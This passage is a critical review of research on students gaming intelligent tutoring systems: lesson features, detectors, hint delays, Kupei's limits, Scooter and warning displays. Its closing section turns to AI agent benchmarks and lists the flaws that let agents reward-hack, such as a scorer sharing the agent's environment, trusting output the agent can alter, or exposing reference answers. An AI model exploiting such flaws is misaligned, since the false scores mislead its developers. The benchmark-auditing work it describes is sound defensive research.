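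Among students who guessed often, Wise and Kingsbury found little relationship between a question's difficulty and rapid guessing (the correlation averaged −0.05). Tutors are a harder case, because Baker and colleagues suggested that students game the steps they find hardest.

Suppose a scatterplot exercise has 20 steps. A student plots 11 of 12 points correctly on the first try, then quickly guesses on the eight steps about variables and scale and happens to get them all right. Keeping the answers flagged as guesses gives her 95%. Dropping them gives her 11 out of 12, or 92%, which looks like a good score for drawing scatterplots but measures only plotting. Counting them as failures gives her 55%, which would be unfair if she knew how to choose variables and was just in a hurry.

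Separate scores for each skill reveal this problem. If the tutor drops the eight answers, it has good evidence that she can plot points but none about whether she can choose variables or a scale. It can then give her new problems on those skills instead of inferring them from her plotting score. Wise and Kingsbury similarly recommend that testers set a minimum number of genuine answers, and check which topics they cover, before treating a score as valid.

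When gaming is rare, even a fairly good detector can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Counting flagged answers as failures would then mainly penalise honest students. Dropping them does less harm, but students who know the material well often answer quickly, and a rule that discards their fast correct answers while keeping their slower mistakes will underestimate what they know.

A designer who can't tell which assumption holds can calculate the score all three ways, as METR, which evaluates AI agents, has done for one model. If the results are close, the choice hardly matters. A range from 55% to 95% means the student needs another test on the steps she gamed.

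## Finding the features of an environment that invite gaming

A new test on the steps a student gamed can show what she knows, but it won't stop the next student from gaming them. To prevent that, a designer has to know where the gaming comes from. If a few students game in every lesson, the tutor needs a way to respond to them. If most of the gaming happens in a few lessons, rewriting those lessons could prevent more gaming without interrupting anyone.

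### Lesson or student?

In 2007 Baker applied a gaming detector to the logs of two Cognitive Tutors to find out whether the lesson alone or the student alone better predicts how much a student games in a given lesson. The results appear in *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues.

| Tutor | Predictor | Averages the model had to estimate | Share of variation explained |
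| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle school | Lesson | 35 | 55% |
| Middle school | Student | 240 | 16% |
| Algebra | Lesson | 21 | 18% |
| Algebra | Student | 58 | 18% |

The lesson was clearly the better predictor in the middle-school tutor. Baker and colleagues also count the tie in algebra in the lesson's favour, because the lesson model estimates only 21 averages and the student model 58, and each extra average fits some of the data by luck. How much it fits depends on the amount of data. Doddannara, Gowda and colleagues count 577 combinations of student and lesson in what appears to be the same algebra data, in *Exploring the relationships between design, students' affective states, and disengaged behaviors*. With 577 combinations, the lesson averages would explain about 4% of the variation by luck alone, and the student averages about 10%. Correcting for this leaves roughly 15% for the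 lesson and 9% for the student.

Most of the variation in gaming in the algebra tutor remains unexplained either way. Some of it must be detector error, but some may come from particular pairings of student and material, such as a student who games lessons on graphs but works honestly on equations.

The lesson's share may also be too high. Students completed only 9.9 of the 22 algebra lessons on average, so the lessons' averages come from different groups of students. A detector that raises more false alarms in some lessons than in others will also make the lessons look more different than they are. This is a real risk, because the 2005 detectors did no better than chance in a lesson they were not trained on.

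### The opposite result in college physics

Muldner, Burleson and colleagues studied six college classes that used Andes, a physics tutor, for homework and test preparation. In *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system* (2011), they found that the student was a better predictor of gaming than the individual problem. An earlier paper on six such classes, *An analysis of gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system* (2010), reached the same conclusion and also found that students differed in where and how they gamed.

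Neither the students' age nor the homework setting can fully explain the conflict with Baker's result. Muldner and colleagues were surprised by their finding in college students, so they checked it with logs from high-school students using the Algebra Cognitive Tutor. The student was again the better predictor. Setting may still play a part, because college students doing homework have no teacher walking past and no classmate beside them demonstrating a trick, so their own habits may matter more.

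The way researchers measured gaming could also affect how much of it they attribute to the student and how much to the lesson. Muldner and colleagues built their own detector for Andes. A detector that treats most fast answers as guesses will flag a quick typist in every problem, which inflates the student's share. One that flags too much gaming on drop-down menus, as the rules Huang and colleagues tested did, inflates the lesson's share.

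Comparing students with problems instead of lessons probably matters less than it seems. Every problem belongs to a lesson, so knowing the problem also means knowing the lesson, and the prediction should not get worse unless few students attempted the problem, which would make its average unreliable. The disagreement is also fairly small in the algebra tutor, where Baker's two predictors had tied before any adjustment for chance.

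Even a settled answer would not tell a designer whether changing the environment would reduce gaming. Suppose ten lessons all have the same hint button, and one student games 5% of the steps in every lesson while another games 15%. Differences between the students explain all of the variation, because each student games every lesson equally. Yet removing the button might halve the gaming of both students. The Andes result suggests that a designer would gain little by hunting for a few bad physics problems, but it does not show that a change to the whole tutor would fail.

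An experiment that varies the environment avoids this difficulty. In *State vs. Trait*, Botelho, Chan and colleagues studied gaming within a randomised trial of tasks on mathematical perception, to see whether it behaved like a trait that a student carries from problem to problem or a temporary state brought on by a problem's difficulty or presentation. The factors behind gaming differed between the trial's two conditions. Because students were assigned to the conditions at random, differences between the students are unlikely to explain this result, and Botelho and colleagues conclude that context contributes to gaming. That supports looking for the responsible features, though it doesn't identify them.

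### Searching 79 features of algebra lessons

Baker and colleagues published such a search in 2009. Six people, including three tutor designers and a mathematics teacher, listed 569 ways in which tutor lessons can differ, then cut the list to 79. The shorter list covered the difficulty of the material, the wording of hints and problems, the layout of the screen, and design choices that make gaming easier, such as multiple-choice steps. The teacher and a curriculum designer coded some features by hand, and the researchers calculated others from the logs. Nobody checked whether two coders would agree, because the aim was to generate hypotheses.

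The researchers had usable data from 22 lessons of a year-long algebra course, although their reported test statistics correspond to 21. They used a detector trained on labelled text replays to estimate how much students gamed in each lesson.

With far more features than lessons, the researchers first used principal component analysis, which combines features that tend to occur together. This produced six groups without using any information about gaming. One group predicted gaming and explained 29% of the variation between lessons. Students gamed more in lessons with these characteristics:

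- A problem used the same number for two different quantities.
- Reading the hints did little to improve later performance on the skill.
- More of the hints referred to abstract principles.
- The meaning of the toolbar icons was not obvious.
- The problems had little text beyond what the mathematics required.
- The hints never gave a direction, such as "try a larger number".
- The hints asked the student to perform some action.
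- The problem text did not refer to a missing part of the screen.

Several of these features would leave a student unsure what to do. For example, if a problem involves 5 tickets at 5 dollars each, a student who reads the hint "use the 5" can't tell which quantity it means. If the next hint explains that multiplication combines equal groups, she may find it quicker to click through to the answer than to work out how to apply the principle.

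The last item, a reference to something that isn't on the screen, was associated with less gaming, even though it should confuse students. Baker and colleagues think this is a statistical accident, since the flaw was common in only one lesson, which students gamed very little. With only about 20 lessons, a single one can have a large influence on the result.

The researchers also tested the features one at a time.

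| Lessons with more gaming | Share of variation between lessons explained | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not consist of equations to solve | 30% | under 0.01 |
| Did not make clear where to enter the first step | 20% | 0.04 |
| Had less text unrelated to the task | 19% | 0.04 |
| Had toolbar icons with unclear meanings | 15% | 0.08 |
| More often ended the hints by telling the student what to do | 14% | 0.09 |

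A model that combined the group of eight features with the first two rows of the table explained 56% of the variation.

None of the features that make gaming easy, such as the share of multiple-choice steps or the number of possible answers, was significant on its own, though a designer might have expected them to matter most. Hints such as "try a larger number" make guessing easier, yet students gamed less in lessons that had them. With only 21 lessons, a feature has to explain about 19% of the variation in gaming to reach significance, so the study would have missed many real influences. It also could not detect the influence of anything the lessons had in common. For example, all of them marked answers immediately, so comparing them can't show how much gaming immediate marking invites.

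The 56% refers only to differences in gaming between lessons. If lessons account for 18% of the variation in how much a given student games in a given algebra lesson, the model explains only about 10% of that variation. Baker, in *Using educational data mining to design tutor lessons*, calls the model almost six times better than earlier ones based on students' characteristics, but those models explained differences between students.

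### An error about problem scenarios

The 2009 paper originally reported, in error, that students gamed significantly more in lessons with no problem scenarios, the short stories a tutor uses to frame math problems. A designer who read this might have added stories to a lesson that consisted only of equations.

Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues, in *Erratum for Educational Software Features that Encourage and Discourage "Gaming the System"*, traced the claim to an analysis error. Among lessons with some text, those with less text did have more gaming. But lessons with no text had less gaming than this pattern would predict. The equation-solving lessons, which have no text, generally had less gaming than the others.

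Baker and colleagues raise two possible explanations for the corrected result, though there may be others. Interesting text may reduce gaming only once there is enough of it, or something else about equation solving may discourage gaming and outweigh the lack of text. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and either way, the study doesn't support adding a story to an equation.

### How much of this could be chance?

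Baker and colleagues tested 79 features and found three with a p-value below 0.05 and nine with one below 0.10, about as many as chance would produce. Even if none of the features were related to gaming, we would still expect about four below 0.05 and about eight below 0.10.

The strongest single feature, whether a lesson consisted of equations to solve, has a p-value of about 0.009. If the 79 features were independent and all irrelevant, the best of them would have a p-value at least this low about half the time. The features are not independent, so the true probability is probably lower, but it is still too high for confidence in the result.

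The group of eight features is better evidence, because the researchers formed the groups before they looked at gaming and then tested only six groups. If none of the six mattered, at least one would still appear this strongly related to gaming by chance about 7% of the time. The result is suggestive, and it fits the plausible idea that confusing lessons lead students to look for a way around them.

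The 56% is less trustworthy, since the researchers added the two extra features after seeing that they predicted gaming. Even with 79 columns of random numbers, the best three would usually explain more than half of the variation among 21 lessons. Baker and colleagues did not search that freely, but their model would probably do noticeably worse on new lessons. The algebra course has few new lessons to test it on, because its students all work through much the same ones, and recording another thousand students would not add any.

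### What students and teachers give as reasons

A confusing lesson does not make everyone game, so researchers have also asked what distinguishes the students who do. In a 2005 questionnaire study, Baker and colleagues found no link between gaming and having performance goals (caring more about doing well than about learning), although such a link had been an early guess. They asked students, for instance, whether they would prefer easy problems they would do well on or problems they would learn from "even if I won't look so smart".

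Students with performance goals worked more slowly, taking a median of 4.9 seconds per answer against 4.4 for other students, and seemed to make slightly fewer errors (p = 0.06). They finished about as many steps as the others and learned about as much. Baker and colleagues suggest that these students wanted to do well on every step rather than get through as many problems as possible. That would make sense, since students who game a Cognitive Tutor finish problems but their skill meters stay low.

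In a 2008 paper, Baker and colleagues compared 13 possible reasons why students game tutors. They first asked 18 teachers who used ASSISTments to choose the three most important. Twelve chose frustration, 11 chose a lack of self-drive, and nine chose performance goals. No teacher chose dislike of the tutor, but one of its creators ran the survey, so the teachers may have avoided blaming it out of politeness.

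The researchers then compared students' questionnaire answers with the gaming that detectors found in their logs. They did this in three studies, two with Cognitive Tutors and one with 323 ASSISTments users.

| Statement or question | Study | Correlation with gaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I am good at math" | ASSISTments | −0.26 |
| "I found many of the items frustrating because they were too hard" | ASSISTments | 0.23 |
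| "I like math class" | ASSISTments | −0.21 |
| "My goal … was to get through as many items as possible" | ASSISTments | 0.10 |
| "I try to finish whatever I begin" | Cognitive Tutor | −0.26 |
| Fear of doing poorly on a new problem | Cognitive Tutor | −0.04 |

The teachers were right about frustration, but the support for self-drive was mixed. Answers to both Cognitive Tutor questions about self-drive pointed in the expected direction, while most of the ASSISTments questions showed no link with gaming. Performance goals, which half the teachers had chosen, had no clear link with gaming in either system. Anxiety, which some teachers had suggested in earlier conversations, had no clear link either.

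The strongest of these answers explains only about 7% of the variation between students. The frustration question also mixes an emotion with its cause, because it asks about items that were "too hard". Students answered at the end of the school year, so those who had gamed for months may have found the problems hard because they had learned little from earlier ones. The researchers count "I am good at math" as a sign of liking mathematics, but it sounds more like a judgement of one's own ability. A student who is weak at mathematics could well be both frustrated and more inclined to game.

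The open comments are more useful to a designer because they describe particular faults. Among the 25% of students who gamed most, nearly all complained of something frustrating: problems that were too difficult, too numerous, badly worded or too wordy. Other students did so much less often. The complaint about too many words seems to conflict with the 2009 finding that extra text was associated with less gaming.

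### Does extra text confuse students?

Doddannara and colleagues looked for the emotion that might connect a lesson's features with gaming. Baker's group had suspected boredom, because students in earlier research with a tutor and a puzzle game were often bored just before they gamed, and a problem with no story might well be dull.

The researchers ran four detectors on the algebra logs, one each for boredom, confusion, frustration and engaged concentration. They compared each lesson's results with the 79 features and five new ones. This took 336 tests, so they used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

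Boredom had no significant link with any feature. Equation-solving lessons correlated strongly with concentration (0.73), which fits the low level of gaming in those lessons. The amount of extra text correlated strongly with confusion (0.79), which is puzzling because the corrected 2009 analysis linked extra text with less gaming. If text confuses students and confusion leads to gaming, lessons with more text should have had more gaming.

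Doddannara and colleagues suggest that extra text may distract students from the material with what psychologists call seductive details. They also point out that designers may write longer scenarios when the mathematics is more confusing, in which case shortening the text would not reduce the confusion.

The emotion detectors were also weak, with A' values between 0.64 and 0.71. One result looks suspicious, since students appeared less frustrated in lessons where they made more errors (a correlation of −0.72). Most teachers would expect the opposite, which is also what the ASSISTments users reported. The detector infers frustration from the same logs that record the errors, so its rules may have produced part of this correlation. The correlations with confusion could have a similar flaw.

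### The experiment that should have tested the features

In his retrospective, Baker defends starting with a search through many explanations, since gaming has many causes, and then testing the promising ones in a controlled experiment. He gives the 2009 study as an example and says his group was already running the follow-up experiment when he wrote the retrospective.

Baker planned to use a lesson on systems of equations that algebra students gamed heavily. The tutor would randomly assign each student to one of three versions:

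- the original lesson
- a version with a giant arrow showing where to work next and fewer wholly abstract hints
- a version with the same arrow and hints, plus extra text to make the problems more interesting

The last two versions differ only in the text, so comparing them would isolate the text's effect. The arrow and the hints appear together, so the experiment could not show which of them had helped. Observers would record gaming, boredom and confusion in the classroom, so the result would not depend on a detector that might be inaccurate on the redesigned lesson. Tests before and after the lesson would measure learning.

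The final test would also measure whether students could apply their knowledge to new material. Other research had suggested that knowledge learned through an interesting story may transfer less well. Adding text could therefore reduce gaming but leave students less prepared for a different problem.

Researchers seem to have collected the data. The project page lists a data set from Hopewell High School for spring 2011, but it gives the number of students as "TBD" and reports no results. The results seem never to have been published, and Doddannara and colleagues still called for an experiment when they later wrote about the same features. The missing results don't show that the redesign failed, since studies go unpublished for many reasons, but without them the 2009 features can't be cited as proven ways to reduce gaming.

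The closest completed test is the study by Khanna and colleagues, in which rewording a seventh-grade lesson more clearly barely reduced gaming. But only the text changed, so a student who didn't know where to enter the first step would still have been lost.

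## Redesigning the environment by blocking, delaying or responding

Rewriting a confusing lesson leaves the hint button and instant marking in place, so students who want to game the tutor still can. A designer can also change how those features work. Blocking removes the shortcut for everyone, for example by hiding all hints until the student has finished. Delaying leaves the shortcut available but makes it slower. Responding means warning a particular student, or giving her extra work, once she appears to be gaming.

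Blocking and delaying don't require a detector, but they also affect students who have never gamed. Responding could spare those students if the detector rarely flags them by mistake. With any of these approaches, a drop in gaming isn't enough to call the redesign a success, because a student who stops clicking through hints may stare at the screen instead.

### A ten-second wait for hints

By 2005, Cognitive Tutors in hundreds of schools made students wait before showing the bottom-out hint. Murray and VanLehn knew of no research on whether such waits worked, so they ran an experiment with 60 students new to calculus (*Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, 2005). The students read a printed tutorial for about 45 minutes, took a 28-item test, solved five problems in a calculus tutor and then took a matching test.

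Hints appeared immediately for 33 of the students and after ten seconds for the other 27. The researchers also asked the second group not to request help unless they really needed it, and warned them of a "substantial delay". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the instructions.

The students who had to wait asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 times for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned. The study counted every request for help, not just gaming, so it doesn't show that gaming fell by two-thirds. Students may have needed some of the help they didn't ask for.

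Murray and VanLehn then looked at the 28 students with the lowest pre-test scores. Those who had to wait gained 4.9 points out of 28, and the others gained 1.8 (p = 0.099). The researchers suspect that stronger students already used help sensibly and did not need to be discouraged. This is plausible, but there were only 14 weaker students in each condition. Even if the delay had no effect on anyone, a researcher who checked the weaker and stronger halves separately would find a difference this clear in at least one half nearly one time in five.

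In both groups, students who requested less help scored higher on the post-test, even after allowing for their pre-test scores. This correlation is weak grounds for restricting help, because students who find the problems hard will both ask for more hints and do worse afterwards. The experiment is a fairer test of whether the requests themselves did harm. If they caused the whole correlation, the published figures imply that reducing them as much as the experiment did should have raised post-test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. A study of 60 students could easily miss an effect of that size.

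A few students found a way around the ten-second delay, which didn't apply to help the tutor offered without being asked. When a student selected an unfinished step or made an error, the tutor offered this help at random, about half the time. These students selected a step, cancelled it and selected it again until help appeared, which would take two tries on average.

Some later papers change the details of this study, describing a two-second delay and students who repeated the same error to trigger help. Li, Zou and colleagues write in *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System* that the delay "simply led students to find an alternate strategy", but Murray and VanLehn saw only a few instances of this. The original study shows why a designer who slows down one source of answers should check whether the software gives the same answers faster somewhere else, but it doesn't show that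 delays are useless.

Delays can also hold up students who are right to ask for help. Li and colleagues point out that, under one well-known model of good help seeking, a student with no idea what to do should ask immediately. The Cognitive Tutors fit this advice better because they delay only the last hint, so a stuck student can still read the first one at once.

Another option is to change how hints appear. In *Unproductive Help-seeking in Programming*, Marwan, Dombe and Price (2020) compared a new, data-driven hint display with the usual hints on request. Students with the new display were less than half as likely to seek help unproductively. But this was a pilot study, and its evidence that the display improved learning was only suggestive.

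### A daily limit on practice

Li and colleagues redesigned Kupei, a learning platform that Chinese students in grades 4 to 9 use at after-school centres. Kupei sets practice in groups of three to five problems and keeps a history of each student's problems and answers. Students had found two shortcuts. Some entered random answers in one set after another until old problems reappeared, then used answers they remembered or looked up in the history. Others opened a set, read the questions, quit to find the answers and came back within ten minutes to type them in.

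Hiding the history might seem the obvious remedy, but many students used it to go over their work with instructors. Students could also have written the answers down, and hiding the history would have affected only one of the shortcuts. Li and colleagues made three other changes:

- a daily limit on practice sets for each concept (the paper gives it as two sets in one place and three in another), followed by a 36-hour wait
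- a reminder to students who had done badly on the first set that the next one was their last chance that day
- a compulsory video or set of notes for students who answered too quickly and did badly

They compared the 15 days before the changes with the 15 days after, using 343 students in mathematics and 345 in English. The table shows the average frequency of gaming per student.

| Behaviour | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | English, before | English, after |
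| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All gaming | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.211 | 0.157 |
| Quitting to find answers | 0.085 | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Memorising answers to repeated problems | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.166 | 0.132 |

Total gaming and quitting fell significantly in both subjects, but the falls in memorising were not significant. In mathematics, the drop in quitting accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In English, memorising fell by 0.034 and quitting by only 0.019, so the redesign may have reduced memorising too. Even so, memorising remained by far the more common shortcut in English. The daily limit slows a student who is working through the whole supply of problems, but she can still finish over several days. Li and colleagues suggest writing enough new problems to make this impractical.

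The study had no control group using the old version during the second period, so something else could have changed between the two periods. By then, the students had used Kupei for longer and may have moved on to different topics. The fall in extra practice (work beyond three sets on a concept) is also weak evidence, because the daily limit made extra practice harder to do.

Students also got more answers right after the redesign. In mathematics, accuracy on the first set rose from 60% to 66%, with a similar rise on the second. The first-set result is odd, because students spent slightly less time on those problems and hadn't yet seen the reminder. They may have learned more from earlier lessons, or the new topics may have been easier. Accuracy rose most among students who had gamed in the first period, but students selected because they had a bad fortnight tend to do better in the next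 one anyway. A test outside Kupei would have been more convincing.

The redesign also affected students who had never gamed. On the second set, the average time per problem rose from 80 to 117 seconds in mathematics and from 30 to 53 seconds in English. Li and colleagues found no clear difference in the slowdown between students who had gamed in the first period and those who had not. The designers wanted students who had been rushing to slow down. Careful students may have become even more careful, or may just have worried about losing access for 36 hours.

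The wait also applies to students who are trying hard and failing. Li and colleagues hope a break will help these students understand the material when they return, but did not test this separately.

### No hints or marking until the end

A randomised trial in ASSISTments went further and withheld both hints and instant marking from one group while they worked. *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) analysed 779 students who worked through algebra problems in nine half-hour sessions. Students in the immediate-help group could request three hints, the last of which gave the solution, and could keep answering until they were right. Students in the delayed-help group could answer each problem only once. At the end of each set, they saw which answers were wrong and could go back and ask for hints.

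Vanacore and colleagues wanted to know whether students who tend to game would learn more with delayed help. But students in the delayed-help group couldn't guess repeatedly or click through hints, so the researchers couldn't tell which of them would have. Comparing gamers in the other group with everyone in the delayed-help group would be unfair, because gamers tend to be weaker students to begin with.

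The researchers dealt with this using a method called fully latent principal stratification. It assumes that each student already had some tendency to game before the trial, even if only the immediate-help group had a chance to show it. Because chance decided who went into which group, this tendency should be about equally common in both. The method works as follows:

1. A detector labels each 20-second clip from the immediate-help group as gaming or not gaming.
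2. A model estimates each of these students' tendency to game from the labels and from information collected before the trial, such as state test scores, anxiety about mathematics and time spent on the pre-test.
3. The model fills in a tendency for each student in the delayed-help group. It starts with the typical value for someone with the same background, teacher and school, then adds a random amount, because similar students can still behave differently.
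4. A second model uses the group, the tendency to game and the interaction between them to predict scores on the algebra post-test.
5. The computer repeats the process thousands of times with different random values, so that the final result reflects the uncertainty about who would have gamed.

Suppose two students have low state test scores and rushed the pre-test. One is in the immediate-help group and games often, so the model can estimate his tendency to game from what he did. The other is in the delayed-help group, so the model has to use a range of plausible values for him, most of them fairly high.

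The fitted effect of immediate help, in standard deviations of the post-test, was:

effect = 0.06 − 0.11*α*

Here *α* is the tendency to game, which is close to zero for an average student and higher for one more inclined to game.

| Quarter of students | Average *α* | Effect of immediate help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least inclined to game | −1.05 | +0.18 |
| Second | −0.23 | +0.09 |
| Third | 0.28 | +0.03 |
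| Most inclined to game | 0.76 | −0.02 |

Vanacore and colleagues conclude that students prone to gaming may benefit from delayed help, but the evidence is weak. An effect of −0.02 is practically zero, and it comes from a straight line fitted to all the students, not from a direct comparison within the top quarter. If we treat the errors in the two coefficients as independent, the 95% range is roughly −0.18 to +0.13.

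The evidence is stronger that immediate help is less useful to students who tend to game. Under the model, the probability of this is 93%. Removing immediate help from everyone would therefore reduce learning among the students least inclined to game, without clearly helping the others.

Students with a stronger tendency to game still did worse when they could not game. In the delayed-help group, each extra unit of *α* was associated with a post-test score 0.37 standard deviations lower. This suggests that gaming is not the only cause of their poorer learning, but the result depends on how well background information predicts gaming and on how accurate the detector is. The detector used Paquette and colleagues' rules, which flagged too much in another tutor's menu exercises.

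The learning lost in the trial's delayed-help group matters less when the goal is only a score, because a test isn't meant to teach. That group used ASSISTments in what the paper calls "test mode", which prevents hint abuse and repeated guessing while the student is answering. A tutor could let students practise with immediate help, then base their marks on new problems without it.

Some designers have added game features to make practice more appealing. In a separate study of this approach, Vanacore and colleagues found that one gamified version improved learning whether or not students tended to game the tutor, while another harmed the students who did. They again found that delayed help may benefit students who game the tutor, but this study seems to use the same trial as their earlier one, so it isn't independent confirmation.

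### Extra exercises from Scooter the Tutor

Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2006), in *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tried responding only to students who gamed. They added Scooter the Tutor, an animated dog that looked pleased when a student worked properly and unhappy when she gamed. Scooter also gave gaming students extra exercises on the material they had skipped. In the scatterplot lesson, for example, a student who got the answer "price" by guessing might have to answer a question about which kinds of variable belong on an axis.

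The exercises make gaming less attractive by taking back some of the time the student saved, and they give her another chance to learn the material. Scooter's disappointment does neither, although some students may not like upsetting the dog. The students with Scooter got both the exercises and the emotional reactions, so the study can't separate their effects.

In the study, 33% of students gamed without Scooter and 18% with it (p = 0.07), which implies about 50 students in each group. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a reduction of 32 percentage points with Scooter to an increase of 1. Scooter probably reduced gaming, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

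Baker and colleagues based this comparison on classroom observation, not on the detector that decided when Scooter reacted. Fewer flags from the detector might only have meant that students had learned to game more slowly, and Scooter's interruptions could also have changed the pauses and sequences of actions that the detector relied on. Observers can make mistakes too, but fooling an observer would not have changed how Scooter reacted.

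On average, students with Scooter learned no more than students without it. But the students who received the most extra exercises gained 46 percentage points between the two tests, compared with about 20 for comparable gamers. In their paper on delayed help, Vanacore and colleagues say Scooter improved learning relative to the control group, which makes the gain sound as if it applied to the whole group.

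The comparison between 46 and 20 points is not randomised, because the number of exercises students get depends on their behaviour, even if they are assigned to Scooter at random. A student who finishes more problems has more opportunities to game a step and receive an exercise, and may learn more simply because she has covered more of the lesson. Scooter may also have led some students to stop gaming early. Those students would have received few exercises, while similar students without Scooter would have kept gaming and been counted as gamers.

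The lack of an average difference also doesn't show that the exercises had no effect. If a quarter of Scooter's students received many exercises and each gained 26 points more as a result, the group's average gain would rise by only 6.5 points. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 40 points, a comparison between two groups of 50 would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so it would probably miss an effect that small.

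A better test would have the tutor decide at random, whenever the detector flagged a step, whether to give the student an exercise on it. Researchers could then check whether students did better on the post-test on the skills for which they had, by chance, received more exercises.

Li and colleagues note that Scooter was never widely used. They don't know why, but suggest it may have been too intrusive, or that writing suitable exercises for a whole year of lessons would have taken too much work.

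### Advice on how to use hints

Telling students how to use help well would take less work. The Help Tutor did this inside the Geometry Cognitive Tutor by giving students immediate feedback when they used help badly. *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) reports a first study with 58 students. The program's judgements correlated with independent measures of help seeking, which is some evidence that it was recognising real mistakes.

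However, Li and colleagues describe the approach as unsuccessful at improving learning of the subject. In a classroom evaluation of a larger package that included the Help Tutor, students learned more about good help seeking, but they didn't learn more geometry or seek help better when working on paper.

One explanation from the Help Tutor's developers, quoted in LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle*, is that students may already know how they should use hints but prefer a correct answer now to the uncertain benefit of learning for later. If so, a message explaining good help seeking only repeats what they know. Scooter's exercises instead reduce what a student gains by ignoring the advice.

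### Warnings and a visible record

Walonoski tried warning messages in ASSISTments. The system counted the questions on which a student gave three wrong answers in a row. Once this count reached three, the student's next attempt brought up a message about guessing. A similar count of bottom-out hints triggered a message the next time the student asked for a hint. Each count fell by one whenever the student finished a problem without repeating the behaviour.

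Most students seem to have ignored the messages. The next action in the log was a hint request after 88% of all warnings about hints and after 71% of students' first warnings. However, the log shows no request just before these warnings, even though a request triggered them, so some of the 88% may be the original request going through after the student closed the message.

The evidence on guessing is harder to interpret. Students usually tried another answer after a warning, but a student who took the advice and thought about the problem would do the same. About 45% of these attempts were correct. Walonoski nevertheless called this warning completely ineffective, without showing whether students paused longer before answering.

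Students may also have ignored the messages because many of the warnings were undeserved. In one group that Walonoski studied, 31% of students received a warning about guessing and 19% received one about hints. The year before, classroom observers had seen only 8 of 145 students gaming. The observers must have missed some, but a student who is trying her best can easily get three hard questions wrong in a row.

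Walonoski also designed a display that would not interrupt anyone, a timeline at the side of the screen with a coloured point for each action. Correct answers appeared high in green, and wrong answers and bottom-out hints appeared lower in red. A student who clicked through every hint produced a repeated pattern of steep drops, which a teacher walking past could recognise. Walonoski hoped that knowing their actions were visible would make students game less.

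Teachers liked the display so much that some asked for it in the planned control classes, which could then no longer serve as controls. Walonoski instead switched the settings for two groups of students partway through. The next table leaves out sessions shorter than 20 minutes.

| Group | Students | Gaming score per day before the switch | After the switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings and display on, then off | 70 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
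| Warnings and display off, then on | 57 | 6.24 | 1.78 |

The score fell by 4.5 points in the group that gained the warnings and display and by 2.8 in the group that lost them (p = 0.08 for the difference between the groups). Walonoski took this as a sign that the combination reduced gaming. But the group that gained them started with a much higher score, so it had further to fall. Gaming fell by 71% when the warnings and display were switched on and by 78% when they were switched off, so something else must have lowered the score in both groups. It may have fallen because students used the tutor on only about one day after the switch, compared with two to four days before it.

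The score also came from the rules that triggered the warnings. A student could avoid both a warning and a higher score by guessing twice and then asking for a hint. Walonoski had planned to measure gaming with a separate machine-learned detector, but it found only about 19% of the cases that observers had labelled as gaming, so he used the simpler rules instead. Even a small set of new classroom observations would have been a better check.

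Displays of this kind may still be useful. Vanacore and colleagues cite two studies in which showing students their behaviour reduced gaming, although neither measured learning. Li and colleagues say that showing students their progress between problems improved learning. But students who game to make progress may also learn to game the display.

### The cost to students who don't game

The studies used different measures, so they can't rank the approaches precisely, but the kinds of evidence they provide can be compared.

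| Change | Effect on gaming | Effect on learning | Effect on students who did not game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-second delay and instructions | Fewer help requests, but gaming not measured | No significant difference overall | Had to wait for the hints they needed |
| Kupei's limits, reminders and videos | Fell in both subjects | Unknown outside Kupei | Spent longer on each problem |
| No help until the end of a set | Both shortcuts blocked during the set | No clear gain for likely gamers | Probably learned less |
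| Scooter | Probably fell | No average difference | Depends on the detector's mistakes |
| Warnings and visible display | Unclear | Not measured | Probably received some unfair warnings |

A rule that applies to everyone can take up less of honest students' time than responses to individual students. In the earlier example, a detector wrongly flags 135 of 900 non-gaming clips. If each flag triggers a one-minute exercise, those mistakes take up 135 minutes of honest students' time. Suppose the same students make 200 genuine hint requests during those clips. Delaying each hint by ten seconds would take up only about 33 minutes in total. The detector would have to leave about 96% of non-gaming clips unflagged, up from 85%, before its mistakes took up as little time as the delay.

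An unnecessary exercise takes up a student's time but may still teach her something. She learns nothing from waiting ten seconds for a hint, and even that short delay may do more harm if it discourages her from asking for hints at all.

Vanacore and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by switching off immediate help only for students whom a detector has flagged. They think everyone else could then keep benefiting from hints, but warn that students who lose them might get frustrated. They have not tested the idea. With the detector in the example, about 63% of the flags would be wrong, so the tutor would usually be withdrawing help from students who weren't gaming at the time.

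## Applying the method to test environments for AI agents

Taking hints away from a class makes honest students learn less. A test for AI agents is not meant to teach, so its builder can close shortcuts more freely. The builder can also search the test's code for shortcuts before any agent runs it.

Developers usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic scorer. A coding benchmark might give the agent a faulty program and a description of the fault, then run checks on the repaired program. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in such environments. Sometimes the score rewards the wrong thing, as a tutor does when it gives full credit for a copied answer. The builder then has to change what earns points. Other times the score is reasonable but the environment leaves a way around the task, as Kupei did by letting students look up old answers. The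 builder then has to fix the bug or enforce a limit that nobody had written down. The boundary between the two is fuzzy because the score and the environment together define the task.

### Auditing a benchmark before agents use it

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, a program that uses a coding agent to search for these flaws, and ran it on ten popular benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the number of benchmarks in which each flaw was a main way to get a false score. Four benchmarks had two main flaws, so the column adds up to 14.

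| Class of flaw | What it means | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the marking | 4 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
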